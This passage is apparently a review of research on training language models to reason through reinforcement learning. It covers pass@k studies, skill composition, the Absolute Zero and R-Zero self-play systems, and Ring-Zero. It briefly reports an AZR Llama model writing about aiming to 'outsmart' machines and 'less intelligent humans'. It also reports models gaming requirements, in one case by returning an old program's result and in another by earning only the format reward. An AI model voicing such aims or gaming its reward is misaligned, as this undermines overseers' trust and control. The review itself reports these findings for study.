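The researchers then trained the models with PPO on grade-school problems from GSM8K, rewarding only correct answers. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three collections mixed the formats at first. Before the end of the first pass through the questions, it was writing almost only TinyGSM-style functions, and its accuracy rose fastest during this switch. Its pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of training. A stronger KL penalty preserved some prose solutions and kept pass@64 stable, with about the same pass@1, so the model could improve without losing all its variety.

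Reinforcement learning usually led the model to adopt the format that was most accurate at the start, even if it was not the most common. In one mixture, the model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, yet it switched to TinyGSM during reinforcement learning. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model settled on that format instead, although TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate at the start, and overall accuracy fell. Reinforcement learning can therefore favor a less accurate format even when every reward is correct.

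Model size also affected the choice of format. After pretraining on the same three collections, the 1-billion-parameter model switched to prose, even though prose had been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM. It ended with a higher score than the smaller model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model could reason better in natural language. The smaller model could leave the arithmetic to Python, because the checker ran any code that a model wrote.

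The choice of format does not explain all the improvement. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM still improved, and 1-billion-parameter models trained on grade-school problems also did better on the harder MATH-500. Their MATH-500 score rose from 33.4% to 43.8% with all three collections in pretraining, and from 4.8% to 9.6% with TinyGSM alone. GPT-4.5 Preview compared wrong answers with their corrected versions and attributed most of the errors to misread questions and faulty algebra or logic, rather than to arithmetic. On AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, pass@1 hardly changed.

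Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, which, like STaR, fine-tunes the original model on its own correct answers. For one 150-million-parameter model, accuracy was still below 45% after three rounds, compared with 60% under PPO. Expert iteration also moved models towards a single format much more slowly, perhaps because each round restarted from the original model.

### Problems longer than any in the pretraining text

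Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its pretraining data. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems and solutions. A problem might describe the animals in several zoos and ask for one of the numbers. Its difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations it requires, and the pretraining problems all required between 2 and 10.

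The researchers then trained copies of this model with GRPO, giving each copy about 200,000 examples from a different range of difficulty. They counted an attempt as correct only if the answer and every required step were right, which excludes the lucky guesses that complicate other pass@k studies.

Training worked best on problems with 11 to 14 operations, a range Zhang and colleagues call the model's "edge of competence". The base model could solve some of these in 128 attempts, so it had successes to learn from. This training raised pass@128 on problems of this length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 points. Training on 7 to 10 operations or on 17 to 20 produced little progress, because the first range was too easy and the second almost never produced a reward.

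They suggest that this explains why studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning expands a model's abilities. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found on ordinary mathematics tests. But the base model already solved nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts, so pass@128 had almost no room to rise. Yue and colleagues' base model solved only 69.1% of new problems in 256 attempts, and training still did not raise that figure. So familiar problems alone can't explain their result, though training problems that were too easy or too hard for the model might.

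A related experiment varied how many of the hardest problems the model saw in pretraining. Reinforcement learning helped most when these problems made up about 20% of the data, raising pass@128 by more than 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. When they made up a larger share, the base model was stronger but gained less from reinforcement learning.

### How little pretraining is enough

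A model may be able to reason about one subject but have been trained on very little text about another. To simulate this, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems about zoos with up to 20 operations and problems about schools with only two. They varied the share of school problems, then trained every model with reinforcement learning on an equal mixture of both subjects, with up to 20 operations.

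When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not teach the model to solve longer ones. At 1%, it did, even for problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points. That 1% is a substantial amount of data for this model, at 100 million tokens, or one per parameter, but it included no long solutions about schools. If the result holds for larger models, zero RL may not need worked solutions to hard problems in every subject, as long as pretraining covers the basics of each subject and harder reasoning in some of them.

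The same study compared reinforcement learning with mid-training on worked solutions at equal computing cost. For a model with $P$ parameters, ordinary training costs about $6P$ calculations per token. GRPO costs about $10P$: $2P$ to generate the token, $2P$ to run the reference model and $6P$ to update the weights. Its cost in ordinary training tokens is therefore

$$T_{\text{RL}} \approx \tfrac{5}{3}\,N\,r\,L,$$

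where $N$ is the number of questions, $r$ the number of attempts at each and $L$ the length of the question and answer together. With six attempts of up to 2,048 tokens, one question costs as much as about 20,000 tokens of worked solutions.

Mid-training and reinforcement learning both used mostly problems with 11 to 14 operations. On new problems of that length, pass@1 was highest when reinforcement learning got 20% of the computation and mid-training got the rest. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, it was highest when reinforcement learning got 80%, so some demonstrations helped in both cases. But with larger budgets, reinforcement learning alone achieved the best pass@128 on the longest problems. Demonstrations therefore mainly made the model more reliable, while its own attempts were more useful for learning to solve problems far from those it had practised. All the models had already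 read 10 billion tokens of worked solutions, so none learned entirely without demonstrations.

Rewarding correct steps raised pass@1 on the longest problems by 4 to 5 points. DeepSeek had abandoned this approach, but in this experiment a program could check every step because it had generated the problems.

### Starting reinforcement learning partway through pretraining

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) studied how early in pretraining reinforcement learning can start. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematical, and saved copies along the way. They trained some copies directly with GRPO, fine-tuned others on one worked solution per question, and gave a third group both treatments in turn.

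GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% in a model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, a model of this size should be pretrained on about 20 billion. With 10 billion or more tokens of pretraining, direct reinforcement learning, which used no worked solutions after pretraining, did about as well as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

The 18% is a favourable result. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, changing only the random seed caused some runs to fail to improve, and the researchers reported the runs that worked. In one failed run, the model appeared to earn only the small reward for using the right format. By 10 billion tokens, this problem had disappeared.

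The comparison changed when fine-tuning used all the solutions in the dataset, an average of 23 per question. This gave better pass@8 and pass@32 than direct reinforcement learning, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards gave the best pass@1. Training on many varied solutions to the same question can evidently give a model approaches that it does not find on its own.

Direct reinforcement learning also scored below the combined treatment on the harder MATH problems throughout pretraining. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores but not the gain from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining closed most of the gap. Some of that text was worked solutions to MATH-style problems, so the improvement came partly from moving demonstrations into pretraining.

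### Expansion and general abilities

Bansal and colleagues argue that fine-tuning causes the narrowing that other researchers attribute to reinforcement learning. Training the base model directly with GRPO raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, but when they fine-tuned the model first, GRPO raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that the fine-tuned model had already learned solutions to the same questions, so it explored less.

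But this does not refute the earlier pass@k results. Yue and colleagues' base models often needed more than 32 attempts to catch up, and several had not gone through a separate fine-tuning stage. Zhao and colleagues also saw pass@64 fall without such a stage. Bansal and colleagues' partly trained models had more room to improve than a finished base model.

The evidence on side effects is stronger. On six tests unrelated to mathematics, fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 4 to 8 points, while direct reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Training a model on its own answers is less likely to change how it writes about other subjects. The benefit may not extend to every skill or to much longer training, since R1-Zero ended up worse than its base model at following instructions.

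The researchers also combined the two methods by calculating a reinforcement learning update and a fine-tuning update separately at each step, then averaging them. The model kept its general abilities and had the best pass@32 of any method that used one solution per question, but its pass@1 was lower than with either method alone. Demonstrations and reinforcement learning can therefore complement each other, but here combining them increased variety and reduced reliability.

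### Predicting the result from the base model

A base model's pass@k gives some indication of whether reinforcement learning will work. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before training generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. They suggest measuring it first, since this takes much less compute than a training run.

The relationship is less informative about the size of the gain, because a model that already solves most of a test will also score well afterwards, even if training adds little. In the experiments with longer word problems, the gain was largest when the base model sometimes succeeded but often failed, and smaller when it nearly always failed or nearly always succeeded. To predict improvement, a developer should therefore look for problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves.

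More attempts per question did not make up for a weak starting point. Bansal and colleagues compared 5 attempts per question with 64 on easy and hard sets of questions, and final scores were similar. The model learned more from each question with 64 attempts, but with 5 it often reached the same score using much less computation.

### Learning to chain two operations

Suppose a model has learned two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. If the task is to apply F, then G, then F to 48215, the correct steps are:

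| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Start | 48215 |
| F | 82154 |
| G | 12154 |
| F | 21541 |

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) used these operations to test three small models. After fine-tuning on single operations, each model could perform both almost perfectly. But none of them solved any of 150 new problems that required chains of two to four operations, with 64 attempts at each problem.

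Next, each model went through 150 GRPO updates on chained problems, with a reward only if every intermediate string and the final answer were correct. Qu repeated the experiment with models that had first seen 100 or 300 worked examples of chains. The table gives pass@1 before and after reinforcement learning:

| Worked chains seen first | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
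| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Without worked chains, only Gemma learned. According to the training logs, before reinforcement learning it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. That could be as few as 6 successes in 128,000 attempts, but it was enough for learning to start.

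A single success can have a large effect because the update mostly strengthens the unlikely choices that led to it. Suppose one attempt in 16 completes the chain above. GRPO gives all tokens in that attempt the same advantage of +3.87. The model already writes 82154 almost every time it has to apply F to 48215, so those tokens can hardly become more likely. Going on to apply G to the new string instead of stopping is less likely, so the update strengthens that choice more. The choice does not depend on the particular digits, so learning it on one problem should help with many others.

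The two Qwen models never produced such a success. Their fine-tuning may have made success less likely, since thousands of single-operation examples could teach a model to stop after one step. A hundred worked chains were enough to fix this. In these cases, demonstrations supplied the first successes and reinforcement learning made them much more common.

Scores on the separate operations poorly predicted whether a model would learn to chain them. All three models had near-perfect scores on F and G, but only one learned to chain them. Models that had practised F alone and then seen 300 worked chains failed almost every isolated test of G, yet they could use G inside some chains, and reinforcement learning raised their pass@1 to between 17% and 40%. Whether a model ever solved a problem from the training set was a better predictor. Gemma's few successes on those problems did not show up even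 in pass@64 on new problems.

### When practice on single steps is enough

The best-known evidence that models can learn composition through reinforcement learning comes from Yuan and colleagues' *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). According to Qu, they taught models individual functions but withheld combinations of them. The models then learned to combine the functions through reinforcement learning, and the ability transferred to new settings. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reuses 24 of the functions, describes them as fixed rules for transforming strings of characters.

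Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, left combinations out of the reinforcement learning as well. They invented notation for four algebraic systems, trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on 12,800 single operations, and tested them on problems with two to five operations. In one system, models had to add movements along a line, with distances written in a coded base-7 number system. For example, "forward ad" plus "back ef" means 3 − 33, which is −30, written "back ec".

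Before training, a model failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After 100 GRPO updates, it solved 22.6% of these problems at least 12.5% of the time, and its average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. Wang and colleagues attribute the jump to more reliable steps, because the accuracies of the steps multiply. For example, raising accuracy per step from 30% to 70% raises success on a five-step problem from 0.24% to 16.8%. In the experiments, the product of the step accuracies correlated with accuracy on whole problems, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

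The researchers conclude that these were new abilities, but 128 failed attempts are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. A model with a 0.24% success rate has about a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in the 1,024 that Yue and colleagues allowed.

Qu's models performed F and G almost perfectly but began at zero on short chains, so multiplying single-step accuracies cannot explain the results. The models lacked the separate skill of continuing from one operation to the next. Wang and colleagues used mostly instruction-tuned models, which had probably learned that skill already, so improving single steps was enough. Their training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had previously done well.

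Other experiments also suggest that models need some exposure to combined skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve parts of algebra problems separately. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought no improvement unless the models had first seen worked examples with two parts. The paper notes that this result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that practicing those skills separately may not be enough for combined tasks.

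Once a model can combine two parts, it can often combine more. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins ordinary problems so that the answer to one becomes an input to the next. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69.4% accuracy on three-part problems when its reinforcement learning included two-part problems, compared with 40.3% when it trained on the original problems alone. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%.

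Reinforcement learning can also be better than imitation at teaching a model to combine skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared the two methods on Llama-3.2-1B. One copy of the model, fine-tuned on combined problems, solved 10.5% of the problems in "Zero-shot", the study's hardest test of transfer. Another copy, which learned the individual skills by fine-tuning and how to combine them by reinforcement learning, solved 36.9%. Demonstrations of complete solutions seem to have encouraged the first copy to memorise patterns, while the second had to learn to use the skills together.

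### Whether new combinations go beyond human priors

A new combination of familiar steps can be a discovery. Most new proofs use established rules of inference, and AlphaGo Zero's unfamiliar corner sequences consisted of legal moves. Very little human work would count as original either if every part had to be new.

Li and Liu judge whether reinforcement learning expanded a model's abilities or elicited existing ones by what the base model could solve in a realistic number of attempts. Gemma failed all 9,600 attempts at the new problems before training and solved almost half of them afterward, which looks like expansion. But it had already solved a few of the training problems, so for a developer willing to sample 128,000 answers, the result was an extreme case of elicitation. Li and Liu also consider where the successful attempts came from. Gemma generated its own, whereas people supplied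 the first ones for the Qwen models by adding worked chains.

Even a clear case of expansion need not go beyond human ways of reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' test, the question specified which operations to perform, and Qu's checker required particular intermediate results. The models learned to carry out unfamiliar combinations but did not have to discover which ones would be useful. The same limit applies to Zhang and colleagues' longer word problems. Correct solutions to the harder school problems often had a different structure from the zoo problems in pretraining, but the questions determined most of that structure.

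Countdown is a better test because the player has to choose the operations and their order. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on and used tree shapes absent from training. They learned balanced solutions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and continued to struggle with solutions such as a − (b × (c + d)), where most of the calculation is on the right. This is evidence that models can assemble solutions they were never shown, although trying combinations of arithmetic operations is a familiar human method.

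*OMEGA* (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning helps models solve mathematics problems that require a different strategy from the training problems. Training improved performance on familiar types of problem, but accuracy on those that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. Results on problems that combined skills were mixed. Models often scored above 69% on each skill separately but failed when a problem required both. These results are weak evidence about the larger models that came later, but they distinguish finding a new method from writing a new solution with a method that people taught the model, two achievements that are easy to confuse in composition experiments.

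## Absolute Zero: removing human-written problems too

R1-Zero learned without demonstrations, but people still wrote its problems and supplied the answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for both. In its Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), one language model invents and solves programming puzzles, and a Python interpreter checks the results. AZR did about as well as models trained on thousands of ready-made problems. R-Zero, a later system that also removed the interpreter, improved for a few rounds and then got worse. Both systems still started from pretrained base models.

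Zhao and colleagues gave two reasons for removing human-written problems. Experts may not be able to write enough good problems as models improve, and a model that surpassed people might learn little from problems people can write.

### Three puzzles from one program

Every AZR puzzle has a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. This program adds up the squares of the odd numbers in a list:

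```python
def f(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 1:
            total += n * n
    return total
```

For the input [1, 2, 3], it returns 1 + 9 = 10. A program like this can appear in three kinds of task:

| Task | What the model sees | What it must produce | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and [1, 2, 3] | The output | Compares it with 10 |
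| Abduction | The program and 10 | An input | Runs the program on it to see if it returns 10 |
| Induction | Examples such as [5] → 25 and [2, 4] → 0, with a short message | A program | Runs it on examples that the model has not seen |

An abduction task can have many correct answers. Here, [3, 1] and [1, 2, 3] are both correct. In induction, the model sees only half of the examples, so a program that only lists the visible answers will fail on the rest.

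Nobody has to write the answers, because running a program is much easier than predicting what it will do. The model can write a problem that it usually gets wrong, and the interpreter will still produce the right answer.

### One round of self-play

Zhao and colleagues gave AZR a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged, and they say the base model could have started without it. Before training, the base model writes an initial stock of puzzles.

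In each round, the model first proposes new puzzles. For deduction and abduction, it sees six puzzles from the stock and an instruction to write something different. Suppose it writes the program above and the input [1, 2, 3]. The system runs the program twice in Python and rejects it if it crashes, returns nothing, gives two different outputs or uses a forbidden module. This program passes and joins the stock with its output, 10. For induction, the model takes a program from the stock and writes a set of inputs and a message about the rule, such as "Some numbers don't count."

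The model then attempts the new puzzle eight times. If $s$ is the share of correct attempts, the reward for proposing the puzzle is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the model correctly predicts 10 in two of eight attempts, the proposal earns 0.75. A puzzle the model solves seven times earns 0.125, and one it always or never solves earns nothing. A puzzle it solves exactly once earns the most, 0.875. The reward therefore favours puzzles that are hard but possible.

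Finally, the model solves a batch of puzzles for a separate reward. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the right format earns −0.5, and a badly formatted answer earns −1. One update then trains the model on both proposing and solving.

The training algorithm resembles GRPO but compares each response with others in the same role and task type instead of with other attempts at the same question. Suppose half of the deduction answers in a batch are correct and the rest are wrong but well formatted. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so every correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and every wrong one gets −1, however hard the puzzle was. A puzzle the model never solves still affects training, whereas under GRPO it would contribute nothing.

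### Results against models trained on ready-made problems

Zhao and colleagues trained AZR from Qwen2.5-7B and from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a version specialised in code. They compared the results with models trained on existing problems, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero for mathematics and two programming models, CodeR1 and AceCoder. The scores are averages over three programming tests and six mathematics tests:

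| Model | Starting model | Ready-made problems | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AZR | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0 | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |
| AZR | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 55.2% | 38.4% | 46.8% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | 8,500 | 54.0% | 38.5% | 46.3% |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,500 | 45.5% | 44.3% | 44.9% |
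| CodeR1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12,000 | 61.3% | 33.5% | 47.4% |
| AceCoder | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22,000 | 60.0% | 28.5% | 44.3% |

The Coder version of AZR had the best overall score, 1.8 points ahead of Open-Reasoner-Zero, but the two models started from different bases. Among the three models that started from Qwen2.5-7B, AZR came second, 1.8 points behind Open-Reasoner-Zero. A model can therefore reach roughly this level without human-written problems, but the table doesn't show that the puzzles it writes itself are better. On mathematics alone, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Oat-Zero scored higher than either version of AZR.

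AZR's improvement in mathematics is still surprising, because it practised only on code. The Coder version gained 15.2 points and the ordinary version 10.9. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with an average gain of 0.65 points for six models trained on programming problems. Four of those six started from an instruction-tuned model that already scored 37.0% in mathematics, so they had less room to improve. The other two are a fairer comparison, because they started from the same model as the Coder version of AZR. They gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, compared with its 15.2.

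Some of AZR's gain could come from presenting answers properly, since its final mathematics score was only about 2 points above the instruction-tuned model's. The tests also included MATH-500, which Qwen2.5 models had partly memorised. On AIME 2025, which is too recent for them to have memorised, the Coder version improved from one correct answer in 30 to three, and the ordinary version from one to four.

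Zhao and colleagues also tried starting AZR with human-written programs from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The model was better at programming early in training, but it levelled off at about the same score as without those programs and did worse in mathematics.

### Larger models and a base trained on code

| Base model | Programming | Mathematics | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
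| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2% → 54.9% | 18.8% → 26.5% | 5.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6% → 61.6% | 23.9% → 39.1% | 10.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0% → 63.6% | 20.2% → 43.0% | 13.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5% → 31.6% | 3.4% → 6.8% | 3.2 points |

Larger Qwen models gained more, almost entirely because their mathematics scores rose more. The 14-billion-parameter model began with a lower mathematics score than the 7-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the test understated what it could already do. But its final score was the highest, so size probably did help. On tests similar to AZR's own puzzles, the two larger models kept improving after 200 updates, while the smallest levelled off. Llama gained less from AZR than from SimpleRL-Zoo's human-written problems, which raised its score by 4.5 points.

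The 7-billion-parameter Coder model started 3.6 points below the ordinary Qwen model in mathematics and finished 0.7 points above it. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that skill in programming strengthens the method. This is plausible because the base model has to write useful problems as well as solve them. Without human-written problems, AZR may depend even more on its base model's pretraining data.

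### Plans in comments and other habits

The trained models worked differently on each type of task. In deduction, they went through the program line by line, tracking its values. In abduction, they tried inputs until one gave the right output, and their answers lengthened most on these tasks. In induction, they checked their programs against the examples. One trace mixed Chinese into an English explanation, as R1-Zero's traces sometimes did.

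When writing programs, the models often put a plan in the comments, notes that Python ignores. One program has the comment "Step 1: Filter out even numbers" above the line that does so, and continues this way to step 7. Zhao and colleagues say this habit emerged naturally and compare it to ReAct, a prompting method that alternates reasoning with actions.

Numbered comments are common in human code, especially in tutorials, so the base models had probably seen many. The examples come from trained models and don't show how often the base models already wrote this way. The examples are better evidence that AZR uses a human habit than that it invented one.

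Performance dropped significantly when the researchers removed comments from the programs proposed as puzzles. They suggest that the comments contained hints that made some otherwise impossible puzzles solvable.

AZR's prompts explain some of its other behaviors. The induction prompt suggests testing the program on each example and revising it if it fails. The prompts for proposing deduction and abduction puzzles recommend trees, graphs, dynamic programming and backtracking for making puzzles difficult. DeepSeek had deliberately kept such advice out of R1-Zero's template. AZR removed human-written problems, but its prompts added human guidance on what makes a good problem and how to check an answer.

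The Llama version also produced what Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment". While planning a puzzle, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans." The researchers took this as a reason for continued human oversight. The prompt had asked for a puzzle that would challenge a test subject, so the model may have been exaggerating its instructions rather than expressing a goal developed through training.

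### Does the model outgrow its base?

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, measured pass@k for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Coder versions of AZR. The trained models did better with few attempts and the base models did better with many, though the base models' lead was not statistically significant. Training on problems it invented therefore did not clearly enable AZR to solve problems its base model could not. Chae and colleagues suggest that the changing supply of puzzles helped keep AZR's solutions varied.

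AZR's puzzles became harder during training, but removing the reward for proposing them lowered the model's overall score by only 1.4 points. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) reports a stronger effect in another system, where the solver soon stopped improving if the proposer was frozen. The results are compatible because AZR uses one model for both roles, so even without the reward, its proposals could keep changing as it learned to solve puzzles.

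Zhao and colleagues also tried to make the puzzles harder by requiring new programs to build on old ones, but the model often wrote a new program that simply returned the old one's result. This met the requirement without adding difficulty.

### R-Zero: agreement instead of an answer key

A Python interpreter can check programs but not the answers to most questions written in words. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the interpreter with a vote. It uses two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the reference answer, even if it is wrong.

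If a share $p$ of the answers agree with the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

$$1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the batch. Five matching answers out of ten earn 1 before the penalty, and nine earn only 0.2. The system then keeps questions with three to seven matching answers and trains the Solver on them with GRPO.

The two copies take turns training. Huang and colleagues tracked the average score on mathematics tests over four rounds:

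| Base model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 16.8% | 27.4% | 27.2% | 25.1% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.7% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 37.0% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6% | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% | 46.5% |

All three models were still better than at the start, but the gains had stopped or begun to reverse. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued training the largest model for ten rounds, after which it scored 11.6 points below its base model.

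Li and colleagues also measured a higher starting score for that base model, 46.2% instead of 42.6%, on tests with the same names. R-Zero again peaked at 49.1%, so its best gain was about 3 points rather than 6.5. More than half of the original gain therefore seems to depend on how the researchers tested the base model.

### Why R-Zero's questions deteriorated

Li and colleagues found that a growing share of R-Zero's questions had no proper answer, because they lacked a needed condition, contradicted themselves or were ambiguous. The researchers had GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, judge 200 questions from each round. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

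Only 27.6% of the questions that passed the filter in the fifth round were valid. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to remove bad questions, since very low agreement often means that a question is unclear. But a flawed question can probably produce the same moderate disagreement as a hard one, so the filter keeps it. The filter also discards valid questions that have become easy.

Li and colleagues tested whether invalid questions matter by training two copies of the base model on 1,273 questions each. In one set, 507 questions were invalid. In the other, GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them. The copy trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9% after training, compared with 46.5% for the other. This is good evidence that invalid questions harm training, although the stronger model's rewriting may also have improved the questions in other ways.

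R-Zero also generated repetitive questions. Three types made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. The repetition penalty missed much of this because it groups questions by wording and depends on the size of each group, and rephrased versions of the most common type fell into 22 groups. If a fifth of a batch repeats one type of question, the penalty is 0.2 when all the repeats are in one group, but only 0.01 when they are spread evenly over 20.

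Even with good questions, voting can reinforce mistakes. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* finds that rewards based on a model's own confidence or agreement consistently raise performance at first and lower it later. These rewards help only when the answers the model favours are usually right. The timing of the decline depends more on the base model than on the details of the method.

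An interpreter prevents this only if the system uses it to check the puzzles as well as the answers. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studied self-play in which a model predicts what programs will print. Without a check on which proposed puzzles entered training, performance collapsed irreversibly under every reward design tested. The same happened in a small artificial programming language, so quirks of Python were not the cause.

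### Attempts to keep self-play going

Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, adds checks for validity and repetition. They first train the Solver to flag invalid questions. During self-play, a frozen copy of the base model compares each new question with eight others and rejects it if any of them is the same type. A question passes about 43% of the time if 10% of the batch is of its type, but only 6% of the time if 30% is.

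R-Quest reached its best score in the tenth and last round, 5.8 points above the base model. This shows that a model can avoid the decline over ten rounds, but not that it can do so without outside help, because the Solver learned to recognise invalid questions from GPT-5.6-Sol's labels. Training on these labels raised the mathematics average by only 0.9 points, so most of the gain came from the subsequent self-play, which the labels made more reliable.

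Other systems also rely on outside help, even when their names suggest otherwise. *Socratic-Zero* (2025) describes its method as data-free but starts with a set of problems and uses a fixed teacher model. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) openly restores some human guidance. *Dr. Zero* (2026) extends self-play to agents that search for information. It reports that these agents, which need no question set but do need something to search, match or beat agents trained on curated questions.

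### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Self-play is applied after pretraining, but some researchers have used reinforcement learning during pretraining, so that a model learns to reason while it learns from ordinary text.

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) turned next-token prediction into a reasoning task. Suppose a document says that a train covers 120 kilometres in two hours, so its average speed is 60 kilometres per hour. The model reads as far as "speed is", reasons about what comes next and earns a reward if it predicts "60". This turns any document into a source of questions with checkable answers. The training made the model better at predicting text and a better starting point for later reinforcement learning.

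*RLP* (2025) does not require checking whether an answer is right or wrong. The model writes a thought before predicting the text and is rewarded for the amount of information the thought adds. For example, a thought that raises the probability of "60" from 25% to 50% adds one bit. The method raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average score on eight mathematics and science tests by 19%.

These methods reduce reinforcement learning's need for special question sets by taking the answers from human text, which makes it more dependent on that text. They also haven't replaced ordinary pretraining. *RLP* applies its method in the last phase of pretraining, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Dong and colleagues' method needs a lot of computation and a base model that can already reason.

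### Training without human text

Another approach is to pretrain on data that a computer generates from simple rules. One source is cellular automata, grids whose cells change according to the states of their neighbours. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model can learn skills from such data that it does not learn from ordinary text, and that the benefits last through later fine-tuning. Earlier studies used such data in place of text, but this paper also tests using it alongside text.

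So far, synthetic data looks more useful as an addition to real text than as a replacement for it. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) finds that a warm-up on synthetic data helps a model learn language, but helps less as the amount of real text grows. Repeated training on only 100 million tokens of real text worked better than every synthetic programme in the study. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on about 148,000 times as much text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of larger scales, though it too treats synthetic data as a stage before ordinary pretraining.

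On narrow tasks, researchers have trained models without any human text. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trains models on computer-generated strings of bits, first by next-token prediction and then by reinforcement learning. A program also generated the word problems about zoos and schools in Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiments. These models benefited from reinforcement learning without human writing, but they needed pretraining on examples from programs that people had designed.

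Minimo, a 2024 system by Gabriel Poesia and colleagues, came closer to AlphaGo Zero. It started with random weights and the axioms of a formal system, such as arithmetic, and learned to propose and prove mathematical statements. Software restricted its output to well-formed statements, so a program could check even an untrained model's output.

AZR, R-Zero and their successors all start with a model that can already write sensible questions and sometimes answer them, so none of them tests whether reinforcement learning alone could produce these abilities from random weights.

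## Ring-Zero: the method at a trillion parameters

AZR and R-Zero changed where the problems came from but used small models. In July 2026, Tang and colleagues, from Renmin University of China, Ant Group and Tsinghua University, instead used ready-made problems with reference answers and applied zero RL to a model with a trillion parameters. As of December 2026, Ring-Zero appears to be the largest published run of its kind.

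The trillion-parameter model learned faster than a 104-billion-parameter one and performed far better by the end of training. But both base models were probably trained on a great deal of worked-out reasoning late in pretraining, so Ring-Zero is better evidence about scale than about learning without demonstrations.

### Four stages of training

| Stage | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reinforcement learning from the base model | Get the model to reason at length |
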